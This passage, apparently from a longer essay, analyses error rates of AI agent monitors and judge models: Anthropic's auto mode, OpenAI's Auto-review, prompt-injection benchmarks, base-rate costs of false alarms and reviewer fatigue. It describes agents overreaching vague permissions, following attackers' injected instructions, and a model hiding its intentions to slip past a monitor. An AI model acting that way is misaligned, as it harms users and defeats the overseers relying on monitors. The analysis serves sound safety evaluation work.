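|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 17% |
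| Auto-review | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach |
| Auto mode, vague requests | 19.8% | 81.0% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. A Claude model labelled the 253 actions with some human checking, and 93 of them never reached the monitor because Claude Code's fixed rules had already allowed them. People might also disagree about what a vague request permits. Still, the result suggests that error rates measured on ordinary work can be far too low for cases where the user's wishes are unclear.

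Anthropic also tested a version of the monitor that received the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Like the row policy in the invoice application, the user's request makes the action harmless but is not part of the action itself.

A monitor can also interpret a permission too broadly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An auditor makes the same mistake when it finds a row policy and assumes the policy covers every table.

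More context can reduce misses too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information, including whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work, and the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. The same command to send code to a repository can be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. Anthropic didn't report how the change affected false alarms.

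Some of the information that monitors lack is about company policy. By default, auto mode trusts only the repository the agent is working in, so it may treat an upload to the company's own storage as a leak. Users can list the services they trust, much as curl lists the bugs it doesn't count as vulnerabilities.

### Scores from judge models

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on severity. Agents worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and shared files, where some documents contained an attacker's instructions. Using fixed rules about what each tool does and what the attacker wanted, a program graded each run from 0 (no harmful effect) to 6 (a chain of escalating harmful actions). Three judge models then graded 188 of the runs from a written account of the agent's actions.

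| Judge | Same grade as the program | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | +0.20 levels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | +0.30 levels |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | +0.01 levels |

The upward errors came mainly from harmless actions that affected someone outside the organisation, such as sending an email the user had requested. The judges mistook these for the attacker's work and graded them 4 instead of 0. About ten such mistakes would be enough to produce GPT-5.5's entire average error, so its bias looks more like a few false alarms of several levels each than a general tendency to overrate. Claude Opus 4.8 also tended to grade harmless runs 2 instead of 0.

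Half of the runs had a correct grade of 0, which a judge can only overrate, so the averages would probably be lower in a sample with a larger share of serious runs. The judges also underrated the worst runs. When an agent's actions escalated over several steps, all three judges graded the worst single action and overlooked the escalation, though this happened in only a few runs.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates tests of a chosen behaviour. The researchers compared scores from 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Each score, from 1 to 10, measured how strongly a transcript showed the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1's scores agreed best with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and the next best model's correlation was 0.75. The researchers had adjusted their prompts to correct these two models' mistakes,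 which probably improved their results.

A rank correlation can't detect inflated scores. If a judge added two points to every human score from 1 to 8, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. But Bloom counts a behaviour as present at a score of 7 or higher, so every transcript that people scored 5 or 6 would also count. Gupta and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. The judge agreed with people most on low and high scores, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic error. With 40 transcripts, though, they could easily have missed a moderate bias.

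*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) also relies on a threshold. Judges score each run from 0 to 5, and the main result is the share of runs with a median score of at least 3. The threshold makes disagreements between 4 and 5 irrelevant to that result and the line between 2 and 3 more important. That line separates negligence from intentional misconduct, which judges may not be able to tell apart from a log.

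Larger audits use judge models because people couldn't read everything. In Anthropic's Petri, one model plays the user and the surroundings while the model under test responds. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditing models each ran 181 scenarios with every tested model, and three judges each scored the resulting 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per tested model. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the designers' choice of scenarios. A bias that affected every model equally wouldn't change the comparison, but a judge could easily be harsher on a model that takes more unusual actions. The post doesn't report how closely the judges agreed with people.

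When Anthropic introduced Petri in October 2025, it described the judges as a way to pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to read. This is a sensible use of an imperfect judge, but people who read only the highest-scoring transcripts will find some overrated ones even if the judge is unbiased, for the same reason that security reviewers mostly lower high ratings.

A judge model's verdicts also depend on the rules it has to apply. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to check coding agents' logs for which files they had read. Its rules count a run as misbehaviour if the agent fails to read a required file or if it reads a file it didn't need, though many developers wouldn't mind an agent reading an extra file. Claude Code's runs on code-writing tasks had one of these faults 23% of the time.

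None of these studies isolates the error of rating a possible harm as if it had happened. Researchers could test for it by giving a judge two versions of the same log, one in which the database carries out a deletion and one in which it refuses. A judge that rated both equally severe would be ignoring the protection that blocked the deletion.

### A million actions a day

If a company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 100,000 is a true violation, there are ten violations a day. The violation rate is invented, but the error rates below are those of Anthropic's auto mode.

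| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| False alarms | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Reviewing time at five minutes per alarm | 7,084 hours | 334 hours |

With both stages, the company would need about 42 people working eight-hour days to review the alarms, and they would find roughly eight violations. The second stage saves 81,000 reviews a day but misses about one violation. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to block no more than about one harmless action in 120,000, nearly 500 times fewer than it does now. This is the base-rate problem from the first section, but violations here are much rarer than flaws were in that example.

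Many of the 4,000 false alarms would probably share a cause. For example, if the company's own storage service is missing from the monitor's trusted list, the monitor may block every upload to it. Adding the service to the list could remove hundreds of alarms.

People might miss real violations among so many alarms. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks like alarm fatigue. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

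The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same study, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. People hired to investigate alarms should also do better than people trying to finish a coding task. But if these investigators caught only 13.6% of the violations among the alarms, the company would stop about one violation a day.

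### Limits of the comparison with code audits

A monitor doesn't have to send its alarms to a person. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, based on OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox allowed 9,280 of 10,000 actions without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At that rate, a million actions would lead to 300 interruptions, compared with 72,000 if users had to approve every action outside the sandbox.

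A vulnerability report sent to a maintainer allows no such response, because someone has to decide whether the code is wrong. The closest equivalent in code review is in training, where Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive checks on models learning to write code because no developer has to read the alarms.

A harmful action that a monitor misses can also do damage sooner than a flaw that a code auditor misses. Maintainers may have months to find a flaw before an attacker does, but an agent that deletes a production database does the damage at once. If a retry costs 10 cents and the deletion would cost $10,000, blocking saves money on average whenever the chance of deletion is above one in 100,000. Under those assumptions, even a perfectly calibrated monitor should raise mostly false alarms, so a false discovery rate that would make a code auditor useless can be reasonable for a monitor.

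Code can contain misleading comments, but an agent under review may also write new arguments to influence each reviewer's verdict. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what the monitor reads so that the agent can't talk it into approving an action. It also removes the results of the agent's commands, which may contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor was worse at catching overreach when both were added back.

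The usual remedy for missing context is harder to apply when one AI model monitors another. The monitor may see an agent cancel a job by number without knowing whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. OpenAI's Auto-review, by contrast, reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does.

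The published error rates mostly describe agents that went too far while trying to help, or that followed an attacker's instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act within the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. The miss rate for such a model could be much higher, and tests on ordinary sessions can't measure it.

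Automatic retries have a limit too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. One retry does little harm. But if the monitor applies a permission incorrectly, it may block every alternative that depends on that permission. Auto mode stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to answer, as in an overnight job, the process ends with the work unfinished.
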